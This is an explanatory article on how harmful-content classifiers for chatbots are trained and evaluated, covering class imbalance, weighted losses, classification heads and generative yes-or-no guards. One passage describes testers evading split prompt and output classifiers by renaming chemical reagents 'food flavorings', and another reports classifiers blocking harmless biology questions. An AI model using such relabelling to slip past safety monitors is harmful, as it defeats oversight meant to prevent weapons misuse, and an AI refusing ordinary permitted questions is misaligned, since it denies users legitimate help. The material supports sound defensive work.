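# Training harmful-content classifiers: classification heads, generative yes-or-no guards, and why some stop flagging

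## What does a harmful-content classifier do, and why does rare harm make it hard to train?

A harmful-content classifier labels text from a conversation with an AI model as harmful or harmless. Companies that run chatbots place these classifiers, also called "guards" or "guardrails", around the main model because some users can get around its training to refuse dangerous requests. Most guards are language models, usually much smaller than the one they protect. A written policy defines what counts as harmful. Some guards cover only weapons of mass destruction, while others cover everything from malware to harassment.

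### Prompts, responses and where the classifier sits

A guard can work from the prompt alone, from a finished response together with its prompt, or from a response that the model is still writing. These are different tasks, because the same prompt can get a safe or a harmful response. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks how to get into a neighbour's Wi-Fi without the password. One model declines and offers help with the user's own network, while another starts listing steps. Only the second exchange (the prompt and its response) is harmful, and a guard that works from the prompt alone cannot tell the two apart. In the paper's corpus, 53% of the prompts are labelled malicious, but only 3.66% of the exchanges are harmful.

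If the guard waits for the finished response, it has the missing evidence, but the system has already used compute to generate text that it may throw away. Checking during generation reduces that waste, but a user who watches the text appear may read some of the harmful part before it stops.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has used several of these arrangements in turn. The system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) had one classifier for prompts and another for outputs. Testers exploited this separation by telling the model to refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings", which made the output look harmless to a classifier that could not see the prompt. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair with a single classifier that checks the prompt, then scores the response together with the prompt, in batches of tokens (words or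 pieces of words), as the model produces it. This took about 50% more compute than the pair, so they added a first classifier that needs less compute. It screens all traffic and passes roughly a tenth to the larger one. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because a flag there only sends the exchange on for the second check.

According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, classifiers check every request and everything else that enters the model's input, such as memory, search results and files, so a document can set off a flag by itself. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes how several classifiers can run at once, each for its own type of harm, alongside human review. Not every flag blocks something. In the system described in Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful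 activity*, Claude assesses its own conversation after responding, and a flag only marks the conversation for later investigation.

### What a false flag and a miss cost

A false flag affects someone who did nothing wrong. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifiers blocked almost all biology queries and sent them to a less capable model. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that even the question "What is protein?" triggered the switch. A false flag can also cost the user money. Anthropic charges for any text a model produces before it is blocked, and for some categories of harm it also charges for requests blocked before any output.

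Anthropic accepted these drawbacks on purpose. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company's own assessments showed the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and that such misuse could be catastrophic. A single gap in the guard can also help an attacker many times. Cunningham and colleagues concentrate on universal jailbreaks, which are attack strategies that work on most questions in a dangerous field. Two months after the release, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules, retrained it, and reported about 85% fewer biology-related switches in its tests.

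A developer therefore needs to know both error rates, as *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) stresses. A guard that finds harm but blocks too many harmless prompts may be too restrictive to use, and one that never blocks harmless prompts but misses harmful requests gives no protection. How many false flags are worth accepting to avoid one miss depends on the harm in question, and no metric can settle it.

### One guard, 10,000 exchanges

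The share of harmful examples in a dataset is its *prevalence*. In the corpus of Mishra and colleagues, it is 3.66%. At that rate, 10,000 exchanges would include 366 harmful ones and 9,634 harmless ones. A program that always answers "safe" would be 96.34% accurate but would miss all 366 harmful exchanges.

A guard that flags 80% of the harmful exchanges and 5% of the harmless ones catches about 293 harmful exchanges, misses 73, and raises about 482 false flags. It makes 555 errors, compared with 366 for the program that never flags anything, so its accuracy is 94.5%, almost two points lower. Because accuracy counts every error alike, it depends mostly on how the guard handles harmless exchanges when harm is rare.

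Other metrics separate the two kinds of error. *Recall* is the share of harmful exchanges that the guard flags, here 80%. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless exchanges that it flags, here 5%. *Precision* is the share of its flags that are correct, here 293 out of 775, or about 38%, so most flagged exchanges are harmless. *F1* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here 0.51. *Balanced accuracy* is the mean of the accuracy on harmful exchanges and the accuracy on harmless ones. The guard scores 87.5%, the average of 80% and 95%, while any constant answer scores 50%.

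All of these depend on how the examples were labeled. For example, Business Today reports that Anthropic's self-assessment system finds 78% of the conversations flagged as potentially harmful by a classifier that is more expensive to run, with a false positive rate of 1%. The 78% doesn't account for harm that both systems miss.

They also depend on a *threshold*. Most guards give each exchange a score, and the developer chooses the score above which the guard flags. A lower threshold catches more harm but also produces more false flags. Changing the threshold doesn't change the *ranking*, which is how well the scores order harmful exchanges above harmless ones. A guard that has stopped flagging is easy to repair if its ranking is good and only its threshold is badly placed, but not if its ranking is bad.

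Two metrics measure how well a classifier ranks exchanges across all thresholds. *ROC-AUC* is the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful exchange scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so random scores give 0.5. *AUPRC* is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall, which is roughly the average precision as recall rises from zero to 100%. Random scores give about the prevalence, which is 0.037 in the example.

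When harm is rare, ROC-AUC and AUPRC can differ widely. Suppose a guard's scores put 482 harmless exchanges at the very top, then all 366 harmful ones, then the remaining harmless ones. Every harmful exchange outranks 95% of the harmless ones, so ROC-AUC is 0.95. Yet no threshold yields a precision above 43%, and AUPRC is only about 0.26. Mishra and colleagues give AUPRC and F1 more weight than accuracy or ROC-AUC for this reason. When they withheld the responses from a guard trained on full exchanges, its AUPRC was 0.052, close to that of random ranking on a test set where 3.56% of exchanges were harmful.

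### Why training sets do not resemble traffic

In real traffic, harm can be far rarer than 3.66%. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thinking and 0.01% contain signs of psychosis or mania. Small shares can still mean many people. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations that point explicitly to suicidal planning or intent, which Platformer calculated to be 1.2 million people a week.

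Harmful examples are common in public training sets. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) audited Aegis 2.0, a widely used collection of human-labeled prompts. They found that 59.1% of its training prompts were unsafe, partly because one file repeats thousands of unsafe prompts. In the test portion, the share was 52.8% after they removed duplicates. Other developers deliberately balance their data. The classifier in *SafeThinker* (January 2026) was trained on 1.2 harmless examples for each harmful one, to prevent class bias. For *Reflex-Guard* (2026), the developers cut 160,583 harmful prompts to 13,000 and added 13,000 harmless ones, because accuracy can be misleading when the data are unbalanced.

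It is also much cheaper to collect known attacks and add harmless text than to label random messages. At a prevalence of 0.05%, a developer would have to label about two million random messages to find a thousand relevant ones. Test sets are selected too. OpenAI deliberately picks cases difficult enough that its models still fail some of them, and warns that the resulting error rates do not represent average traffic.

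The table shows how the results of the running example's guard change when only the prevalence of harmful content changes. It applies the guard's 80% recall and 5% false positive rate to 10,000 items from three sources.

| Share harmful | Harmful items caught | False flags | Precision | Accuracy of the guard | Accuracy of always answering "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52.8% (Aegis 2.0 test prompts) | 4,224 | 236 | 95% | 87.1% | 47.2% |
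| 3.66% (running example) | 293 | 482 | 38% | 94.5% | 96.3% |
| 0.05% (signs of suicidal thinking) | 4 | 500 | 0.8% | 95.0% | 99.95% |

With the same guard, the share of flags that are correct falls from 95% to less than 1%. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

The table assumes that recall and the false positive rate stay the same on new data, but they often get worse. The guards that Alderete and colleagues trained on Aegis 2.0 flagged between 27% and 66% of harmless prompts that merely look harmful, while a larger model given instructions but no such training flagged 2% to 3%. They suggest that the surplus of unsafe training prompts may have contributed, which is plausible, though their experiment did not isolate its effect. Developers can correct for some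 of this by choosing the threshold on realistic data. Cunningham and colleagues set theirs so that the classifier flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Their final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic, down from 0.38% for its 2025 predecessor. The running example's 5% false positive rate is very high by comparison.

A developer could instead train on data that resemble traffic. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) points out that many safety applications consist of finding rare threats among mostly safe examples, and its experiments include training sets that are 99% or 100% safe. But a guard trained on such data may have the opposite problem and flag too little.

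### How rarity gets in the way of learning

Developers usually start with a language model already trained on a large body of general text. They then *fine-tune* it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, here texts labeled "harmful" or "harmless". The starting model can be an *encoder* or a *decoder*. An encoder has been trained to fill in hidden words, and its internal representation of each token draws on the whole text, before and after that token. Chatbots are decoders, which have been trained to predict the next token and represent each token using only the text up to that point.

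Full fine-tuning adjusts all of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. *LoRA*, short for low-rank adaptation, keeps the original weights fixed. For each large weight matrix, it trains two thin matrices whose product is added to the large one. If the large matrix is 1,024 by 1,024, a thin pair with an inner dimension of 16 has 32,768 entries to train instead of 1,048,576. Alderete and colleagues used an inner dimension of 16 on models with 400 million weights and trained about 8.1 million.

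In either case the model produces a *logit*, a raw score that can be any number. With two classes, the logit is the logarithm of the odds, so if *p* is the probability of harm, the logit is ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). A logit of 0 means 50%, and −3.27 means 3.66%. Training compares this probability with the label using a loss called *cross-entropy*, which is −ln of the probability the model gave the correct class. For a harmful exchange, the loss is 0.11 if the model gives a 90% probability of harm and 4.6 if it gives 1%. Training changes the weights step by step to reduce the average loss.

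Suppose a guard starts out giving each of the 10,000 exchanges a 50% probability of harm. Its average loss is 0.693. It can reduce this to 0.157 by giving every exchange the same probability, 3.66%, without using the content of any of them. At a threshold of 50%, such a guard never flags anything. To reduce the loss further, it has to learn what distinguishes the 366 harmful exchanges from the 9,634 harmless ones. But it trains on small batches, and if each batch holds 32 randomly drawn exchanges, about 30% of the batches contain no harmful exchange.

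Guards come in two main designs. One adds a *classification head*, a small new layer that turns the model's internal state into one score per class. The guards in *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) use this design and were trained on Aegis 2.0. The other design, the *generative guard*, keeps the language model's ordinary output and gives its decision as a word such as "safe" or "unsafe", in a single *verdict token*. Encoders normally use a classification head, while decoders can use either design. Developers can train both with cross-entropy and multiply the loss on harmful examples to make up for their rarity. When a guard then lets nearly everything through, the cause could be the form of its output or the loss used to train it.

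## How does a classification head learn, and what does weighting the loss change?

A language model produces a vector (a list of numbers) for every token it processes. A classification head turns these vectors into one score per class. The head is usually tiny compared with the model, so training this kind of guard mostly means adjusting the model until its vectors for harmful and harmless exchanges differ in some simple way.

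### From tokens to a probability

The guard first splits the exchange into tokens and looks up a starting vector for each. The model's layers then update these vectors, mixing in information from other tokens. A token's vector after the last layer is its *final hidden state*. In Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google, this vector contains 2,048 numbers, so an exchange of 300 tokens becomes 300 such vectors.

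The head needs one vector for the whole exchange, and producing it is called *pooling*. With an encoder, developers often average the hidden states of all the tokens, since each already draws on the whole text. With a decoder, they usually take the hidden state of the last token, because it is the only one computed from the complete exchange. An average would include states computed before anything harmful appeared. Exchanges in a batch differ in length and the software pads the shorter ones, so the head has to use the last real token rather than the last position.

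A *projection* then multiplies the pooled vector by a matrix with one row per class, giving one logit for "harmful" and one for "harmless". *Softmax* turns these into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results. If the logits are 1.2 for harmful and −0.8 for harmless, the probability of harm is 0.88. The probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits, here 2, which equals the log of the odds of harm. A head with two logits is therefore equivalent to a head with one.

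The last step is to compute the cross-entropy loss, which here is 0.13 if the exchange is harmful. Training then adjusts the weights using the slope of the loss with respect to the logit. If *q* is the guard's probability of harm, the slope is *q* − 1 for a harmful exchange and *q* for a harmless one. An exchange that the guard classifies correctly and confidently therefore has almost no effect on the next weight update, while a confident mistake has a large effect.

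### New weights and old ones

A decoder has a head that predicts the next token, with one row for each token in its vocabulary. In *Sparsity May Be All You Need*, Rios, Dognin and colleagues (2025) describe how to replace it with a classification head. In Gemma 2B, this replaces a matrix of about 524 million weights (256,000 rows of 2,048) with one of 4,096 (2 rows of 2,048). If the model hasn't been trained to follow instructions, they fill the new matrix with random numbers small enough that the guard initially gives each class a probability of about 50%, and the loss starts at 0.693. If it has, they put a yes-or-no question in the prompt and copy the old head's rows for "Yes" and "No" into the new head. The guard then starts with whatever ability the model already had to answer the question.

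The layers below the head start with their pretrained weights. In *LoRA-Guard*, Elesedy, Esperança and colleagues (2024) froze a chat model and added pairs of LoRA matrices to the parts that control which tokens draw information from which others. One matrix in each pair started with random values and the other with zeros, so their product was zero and the new, randomly initialized head at first received the chat model's original hidden states. The model works as a guard when the LoRA matrices and new head are switched on, and switching them off and restoring the old head returns the original chat model. The guards they trained on ToxicChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, each added only 3.4 to 4.5 million LoRA weights to a model with one to eight billion.

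### Putting a weight on the harmful class

In the running example, the 366 harmful exchanges contribute little to the average loss because there are 9,634 harmless ones. *Weighted cross-entropy* multiplies the loss on each harmful exchange by a factor *w*, making it −*w* ln *q*, and leaves the loss on each harmless exchange at −ln(1 − *q*).

Developers often set the weights by *inverse frequency*, so that each class has the same total influence. Elesedy and colleagues multiply the loss on harmful examples by the number of harmless examples divided by the number of harmful ones, which is 9,634 / 366, or about 26.3, in the running example. In *AISPACE at SemEval-2024 task 8*, Gu and Meng (2024) train classifiers to recognize machine-written text and give each class the weight *N* / (*N*ᵢ × *C*), where *N* is the number of examples, *N*ᵢ the number in that class and *C* the number of classes.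 Here that gives 13.7 for harmful exchanges and 0.52 for harmless ones. The ratio is again 26.3, so the two formulas differ only in the overall size of the loss.

With these weights, the guard can no longer reduce its loss by giving every exchange the same 3.66% probability of harm. The best constant probability is now 50%, which is where a new head starts, so the guard can reduce its loss only by finding differences between harmful and harmless exchanges.

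Weighting the loss may improve accuracy only modestly. In a task where the largest class was about five times the size of most others, Gu and Meng measured 90.5% accuracy without weights and 91.5% with them, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Training for five epochs (passes through the data) instead of three raised accuracy to 97.3%.

Weighting classes by inverse frequency favours the harmful class only when that class is rarer. Mitra and Sankhala (2022), in *Multilingual Hate Speech and Offensive Content Detection using Modified Cross-entropy Loss*, gave rarer classes higher weights, but their English training set had 2,501 hateful or offensive posts and 1,342 others, so an error on a harmless post added more to the loss. In Aegis 2.0, 59.1% of the training prompts are unsafe, so inverse-frequency weighting would give an unsafe prompt 0.69 times the weight of a safe one.

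### What the weight does to a perfectly fitted guard

Suppose that among exchanges with a certain content, a share *p* is truly harmful, and the guard gives all of them the same probability *q*. The average weighted loss is

−*wp* ln *q* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*).

The best *q* is where the slope of this expression is zero:

−*wp* / *q* + (1 − *p*) / (1 − *q*) = 0, which gives *q* = *wp* / (*wp* + 1 − *p*).

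The weighted odds, *q* / (1 − *q*), equal *w* × *p* / (1 − *p*), or *w* times the true odds. The logit is the log of the odds, so the weight adds ln *w* to it. A weight of 26.3 raises every logit by 3.27.

| True probability of harm | Logit without weight | Logit with weight | Guard's output with weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −4.60 | −1.33 | 0.21 |
| 3.66% | −3.27 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 5% | −2.94 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
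| 20% | −1.39 | 1.88 | 0.87 |
| 50% | 0 | 3.27 | 0.96 |

An exchange with a 5% chance of being harmful gets an output of 0.58, so a guard with a threshold of 0.5 flags it. The output exceeds 0.5 whenever *p* exceeds 1 / (1 + *w*), which is about 0.037 here. A developer could get the same flags by training without weights and lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.037. In a perfectly fitted guard, the weight adds the same amount to every logit, so it doesn't change the order of the exchanges, and ROC-AUC and AUPRC stay the same.

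The threshold of 0.037 equals the prevalence because, with inverse-frequency weights, the guard flags every exchange that is more likely than average to be harmful. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) notes that such weights optimize balanced accuracy when data are unlimited. Catching one more harmful exchange raises the accuracy on harmful exchanges by 1/366, and one more false flag lowers the accuracy on harmless ones by 1/9,634, so one catch offsets 26.3 false flags.

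But the makeup of the training set doesn't determine how many false flags a miss should count for. At a prevalence of 0.05%, the same formula would make one miss count as much as 1,999 false flags. Some developers soften the weights by taking the square root of the ratio, which Zhao and Thrampoulidis describe as a robust choice in earlier experiments. In the running example, that gives a weight of about 5.1 and an equivalent threshold of 0.16. A developer who knows roughly how many false flags a miss should count for can use that number directly, either as the weight or to set the threshold.

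### When weighting is more than a threshold change

The derivation assumes that the guard can give each kind of exchange its own best probability. A guard with limited capacity can't, and the weights influence which errors it makes. Suppose a simple guard can use only one of two cues. A narrow cue appears in 150 harmful exchanges and 10 harmless ones, and a broad cue appears in 300 harmful exchanges and 2,000 harmless ones. The narrow cue gives the lower average loss without weights (0.108 against 0.127), but the broad cue does when harmful exchanges have a weight of 26.3 (0.49 against 0.53, after dividing by the total weight). The two guards would rank the exchanges differently, so changing the threshold could not turn one into the other.

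With small batches, weighting also makes each training step noisier. If a batch has no harmful exchanges, every exchange pushes the guard towards "harmless" and the weight has no effect. In a batch of 32 with three harmful exchanges, those three have a combined weight of 79, against 29 for the rest. The pushes balance out over many batches.

Sometimes the weights don't even balance the harmful and harmless exchanges. PyTorch, a software library many developers use for training, has a standard cross-entropy function that by default divides each batch's loss by the sum of the weights in it. Harmful exchanges have the larger weight, so a batch that contains them is divided by a larger number, which reduces their influence. With batches of 32, a nominal weight of 26.3 works like a weight of about 17. Developers who are short of memory often process a few exchanges at a time, and with two at a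 time the effective weight falls to about 2. PyTorch's separate function for a single logit doesn't divide by the weights, so the two functions can produce different guards from the same settings.

When training stops also matters. Zhao and Thrampoulidis trained a small network on images of four handwritten digits, with 100 examples each of two digits and 10 each of the other two. Without weights, the network could tell the common digits apart by step 40 and separate common from rare ones by step 150, but only began to tell the rare digits apart at step 183. With inverse-frequency weights, it had made balanced progress on all three distinctions by step 70.

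To explain the order, they analyzed a simplified network in which the time needed to learn a distinction is inversely proportional to how strongly it shows up in the labels. Distinctions between common classes show up more strongly, so the network learns them first. Square-root weights make it learn all the distinctions at about the same speed, and all versions reach the same solution if training continues. With only two classes, the network has just one distinction to learn, so the result applies more to guards that sort harm into categories, some of them rare, than to a plain harmful-or-harmless guard.

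### Why the effect of weights can fade

If training runs long enough, loss weights may stop mattering for two classes as well. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 images of each and loss weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of one class to 256:1 in favour of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks called dogs, but after 1,000 epochs they had no clear effect. On average, 82% of the differently weighted networks agreed on a test image, compared with 78% of networks that had the same loss weights but different random starting points. The 82% is probably a little high because it comes from majority votes over nine runs at each weight, but the weights clearly weren't producing very different classifiers.

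The reason is that a large network can *separate* its training data, that is, classify every example correctly. It can then keep lowering the cross-entropy by making all its logits larger. For a correctly classified example whose logit is a distance *m* from zero, the loss is roughly *e*^(−*m*). Multiplying this by *w* has the same effect as reducing *m* by ln *w*. A shift of 3.27 is large when typical logits are 2 or 3, but makes little difference once they reach 50.

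Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved a version of this for linear classifiers. When the data are separable, training ends at the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the classes, and the weights affect only how fast it gets there. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, explain why. Giving an example a weight of 26 is the same as putting 26 copies of it in the training set, and copies in the same spot don't change where the widest gap is. Xu and colleagues also found that when the data are not separable, the weights do shift the final boundary.

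Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT, a widely used encoder, to recognize sentences with the same meaning. With the more extreme weights, the share of positive answers took more than 100 epochs to settle, whereas developers typically fine-tune BERT for three or four. A guard trained for a few epochs therefore probably keeps much of the effect of its weights. How much it keeps depends on when training stops, so a weight of 26.3 may not produce a shift of 3.27 in the finished guard.

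Label errors don't necessarily protect against fading. When Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the labels, the network could still fit all of them, and the weights still had little effect. Nor did weights correct an imbalance between cats and dogs in the training set, whereas removing examples of one class did change the network's answers. (Resampling is one of the repairs for a guard that has stopped flagging.)

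In the original experiments, L2 regularization, a penalty on large weights inside the network, restored some of the weighting's effect, presumably because it keeps the logits from growing. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not. A later replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), confirmed that the effect fades and that L2 helps when classes are balanced, but found that L2 restored nothing when they were unbalanced. Developers shouldn't count on L2 for guards, because the unbalanced case is the one that matters there.

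Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to the loss function. With cross-entropy, the loss on a correctly classified example shrinks exponentially as its logit grows, which is why a constant factor stops mattering. They used a loss that shrinks more slowly, like 1/*m*, and showed that the weights then affect the final boundary even in networks that separate the data. On image datasets, this beat weighted cross-entropy by up to 9% in test accuracy. In their theory, the best weight was around the cube of the class ratio, or about 18,000 in the running example. I'm reluctant to recommend that weight for guards, because the proof concerns linear classifiers with far more dimensions than examples.

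Many developers keep the model frozen and train only the head, which has too few parameters to fit every example once the training set is large enough. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, found that weighting works in this case but that the class ratio is too small a weight. The right weight depends on the length of the hidden state divided by the number of training examples. With 50,000 exchanges at the running example's prevalence and a hidden state of 2,048 numbers, their formula gives a weight of about 58 for equal error rates on both classes, compared with the class ratio of 26.3. With only 10,000 exchanges, no finite weight makes the error rates equal, and the guard still misses harmful exchanges at a higher rate than it flags harmless ones.

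The formula assumes bell-shaped clusters of data and a squared loss. Real hidden states also tend to vary in fewer directions than they have dimensions, so the formula's estimates are probably too pessimistic. But in the paper's experiments with photographs, the best weight also rose as the number of examples fell.

### What weighting costs

A weighted guard's output can no longer be read as a probability. In the running example, an output of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 with the weighting. Without it, the odds are about 0.34 to 1, a true probability of around 25%. A company that suspended accounts at "90% certain" would be wrong about three times out of four at that score. If the guard fits its data well, the developer can correct this by subtracting ln *w* from every logit. If the weight has partly faded, or the software has diluted it, the developer has to estimate the right amount to subtract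 from labeled exchanges at a realistic prevalence.

Weighting also magnifies some labeling mistakes. If annotators wrongly mark one in 200 harmless exchanges as harmful, they add 48 false examples to the 366 real ones. Without weights, these 48 examples make up about 0.5% of the training data. Inverse-frequency weights give the harmful class half of the total influence, which gives these mistakes almost 6% of it.

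Harmless exchanges wrongly labeled "harmful" can affect the guard even more, because training responds most to confident mistakes. If the guard gives such an exchange a 1% probability of harm, the slope of the loss is 0.99 without a weight and about 26 with one. For a correctly labeled harmless exchange with the same output, the slope is 0.01. With the weight, one wrong label at this output therefore affects the guard as much as about 2,600 correct ones. It makes sense to check the harmful labels by hand before using a large weight, which is feasible when there are only a few hundred.

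### The losses behind some real guards

Some guards with a classification head don't use class weights. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) presents an encoder with 0.3 billion parameters. Its input is a list of the possible labels, such as "safe", "unsafe" and the names of 14 kinds of harm, followed by the text. Each label has a marker token in front. The encoder processes the list and the text together, and then, in place of the usual pooling, a small two-layer network turns each marker's hidden state into a logit. That hidden state already combines the label with the text, so the same network can score every label.

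GLiGuard's loss is ordinary cross-entropy for "safe" or "unsafe", plus a separate yes-or-no cross-entropy for each kind of harm and each jailbreak strategy. The developers added a term that discourages extreme probabilities after early versions turned out overconfident. None of these terms gives extra weight to the harmful class. In the version behind the main results, the guard treats a text as unsafe if either its overall prediction or its harm-category predictions indicate a problem. Like a class weight, this rule catches more harm but also flags more safe texts. Unlike a class weight, it is applied after training, so the developers can remove it without retraining.

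Meta's Prompt Guard 2 comes in two sizes, with 86 million and 22 million parameters, both based on the DeBERTa family of encoders. It has the narrower job of detecting explicit jailbreak techniques in text that reaches a model. According to *LlamaFirewall* (2025), the model's training adds an energy-based loss to improve precision on text unlike the training data. The *energy* of an input is low when at least one of its logits is high. Cross-entropy can't control energy, because adding the same number to both logits leaves the probabilities unchanged. Developers typically add a loss that does control it to keep a classifier from being confident about unfamiliar inputs. In Prompt Guard 2, this loss is meant to reduce false flags, whereas adding weight to the harmful class would increase them.

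LoRA-Guard uses inverse-frequency weights, but its results show that these don't ensure high recall at a fixed threshold. On ToxicChat, with a threshold of 0.5, its three versions had a recall of 87% to 90% and a precision of 69% to 78%. Higher recall than precision is what one would expect from a weight that makes flagging easier. On a second dataset, from OpenAI, recall was only 34% to 44%, even though the guards ranked the prompts about as well as Llama Guard, a generative guard whose recall was 73%. Part of the reason may be that Elesedy and colleagues counted a prompt as harmful in testing if any of its eight category labels was missing, while missing labels played no part in training.

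The labels are less likely to explain the variation between runs. For the version based on Llama 3, recall on OpenAI's dataset differed by 61 percentage points between the best and worst of three training runs, while AUPRC differed by only 0.09. Elesedy and colleagues trained for up to 20 epochs on ToxicChat and kept the version with the best AUPRC. They also used AUPRC to choose the stopping point for OpenAI's dataset. AUPRC measures only ranking, so it stays the same if all the logits shift up or down together. A developer who selects a guard this way still has to choose its threshold afterwards, on separate data, even if the loss weights were meant to make 0.5 the right threshold.

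## How does a language model give a yes-or-no verdict?

A generative guard uses the language model's existing layers. Its developer puts the exchange into a prompt with a question about it, and the model answers with a word by predicting the next token, as it would in a chat. The model also computes a score for that word, and this score has almost the same mathematical form as the output of a classification head.

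### One classification from start to finish

When a user asks a chatbot how to get into a neighbour's Wi-Fi and it starts listing steps, the guard's software first copies the exchange into a *template*, a fixed text with gaps. Google's *ShieldGemma* (2024) uses one for its guards, which have 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The template describes the guard model as a policy expert, gives the prompt and response between markers, and states one rule, such as "No Hate Speech", with a one-sentence definition. The model must then say whether the response violates the rule, starting its answer with "Yes" or "No". For the Wi-Fi exchange, a developer might write a rule against helping people break into networks.

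The model processes the whole text in one *forward pass*, a single run through all its layers, so the last token's final hidden state depends on the rule, the exchange and the question. The *vocabulary head*, which predicts the next token, uses this vector to compute a logit for every token the model can produce, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Suppose "Yes" gets 78%, "No" gets 17.4%, and all other tokens total 4.6%. "Yes" is the most probable token, so it becomes the verdict token and the guard flags the exchange.

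A one-word verdict takes one forward pass, the same as a classification head. Each further token takes another pass, although the software can reuse most of the earlier computation. ShieldGemma's template also asks for step-by-step reasoning after the verdict, but Google trained the guards to output only "Yes" or "No". Reasoning in that position couldn't have changed the verdict anyway, because the model would already have produced it. (Some guards reason before the verdict, where it can.)

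### From "safe" and "unsafe" to longer replies

In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Meta model to answer "safe" or "unsafe". Their template lists numbered categories of harm and what each one allows and forbids, followed by the conversation and instructions for the output. If the verdict is "unsafe", a second line gives the codes of the violated categories, such as "O3" for criminal planning. Each verdict word is a single token in this model's vocabulary, so the model gives its verdict in one token. The same guard can classify prompts or responses, depending on whether the instructions name the user or the agent. In one example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, which is safe, and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo, which is unsafe under O3.

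*WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) added a question about refusals. Its guard gives three yes-or-no answers: whether the request is harmful, whether the response is a refusal, and whether the response is harmful. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to kill a Python process (stop a running program), its response is harmless, so a guard that checks only for harm can't detect the needless refusal.

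Newer guards use variations on these formats. *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024) describes IBM guards whose template is close to ShieldGemma's. Ollama's *Granite Guardian 4.1* describes a later version that can either give a quick yes-or-no answer or reason first, and IBM provides a guide to writing custom criteria for it. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a generative guard with a third possible verdict, "Controversial", and a separate version that uses classification heads to check text as it is being written. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two models that reason about a developer's policy before giving a conclusion.

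| Guard | Policy in the prompt | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | List of categories, which the developer can edit | "safe", or "unsafe" and category codes |
| ShieldGemma | One rule at a time | "Yes" (violation) or "No" |
| WildGuard | Fixed instructions | Three yes-or-no answers |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 | One risk definition at a time | "Yes" (risk present) or "No" |
| Qwen3Guard, generative version | Fixed policy and categories | "Safe", "Controversial" or "Unsafe", then categories and, for responses, whether the chatbot refused |
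| gpt-oss-safeguard | Any policy the developer writes | Reasoning, then a conclusion |
| Granite Guardian 4.1 | Built-in or custom criterion | "yes" (criterion met) or "no", with optional reasoning |

To create the "Controversial" labels, the Qwen Team split their training data in half. They trained a stricter and a looser model on each half, using different mixes of safe and unsafe examples, and applied both to the other half. They labeled an example "Controversial" when the two models disagreed on it. A developer can treat controversial texts as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode).

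The better mode depends on how strict the test labels are. On prompts from ToxicChat, the largest version has an F1 of 0.69 in strict mode and 0.83 in loose mode. On Aegis, the predecessor of Aegis 2.0, it has 0.91 in strict mode and 0.76 in loose mode. The Qwen Team's reported average of 0.90 over seven English prompt datasets uses the better mode for each dataset. With either mode fixed, the average is about 0.86, slightly below the 0.87 of PolyGuard, a competing guard. To get the higher average, a developer needs labeled examples from each source of traffic to choose the mode for that source.

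### Where the guard's policy comes from

A developer can use a general chat model as a guard without further training. The ShieldGemma team did this with OpenAI's GPT-4 for comparison, giving it their own template and converting the log probability of its first token into a score. With this method, the policy exists only in the prompt, and the model may not separate the policy's rules as the developer intended. GPT-4 classified 76% of the hate speech examples as harassment too, though some of these answers were probably right because the two categories overlap.

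Prompted models can also label training data for smaller guards. Rao and colleagues had GPT-4 label synthetic examples and compared its labels with those of human annotators on 500 of them. The labels agreed on 92% of the examples for harmful prompts, 82% for harmful responses and 95% for refusals.

Other guards learn one fixed policy from labeled examples. WildGuard was trained on 86,759 examples and Qwen3Guard on more than 1.19 million. Qwen3Guard's template contains the policy, but the Qwen Team describe no training in which the policy varies, and they list as a limitation that the model has no mechanism for adapting to other policies. If the policy text is the same in every training example, a model can learn the labels without using the text, so editing it later may have little effect.

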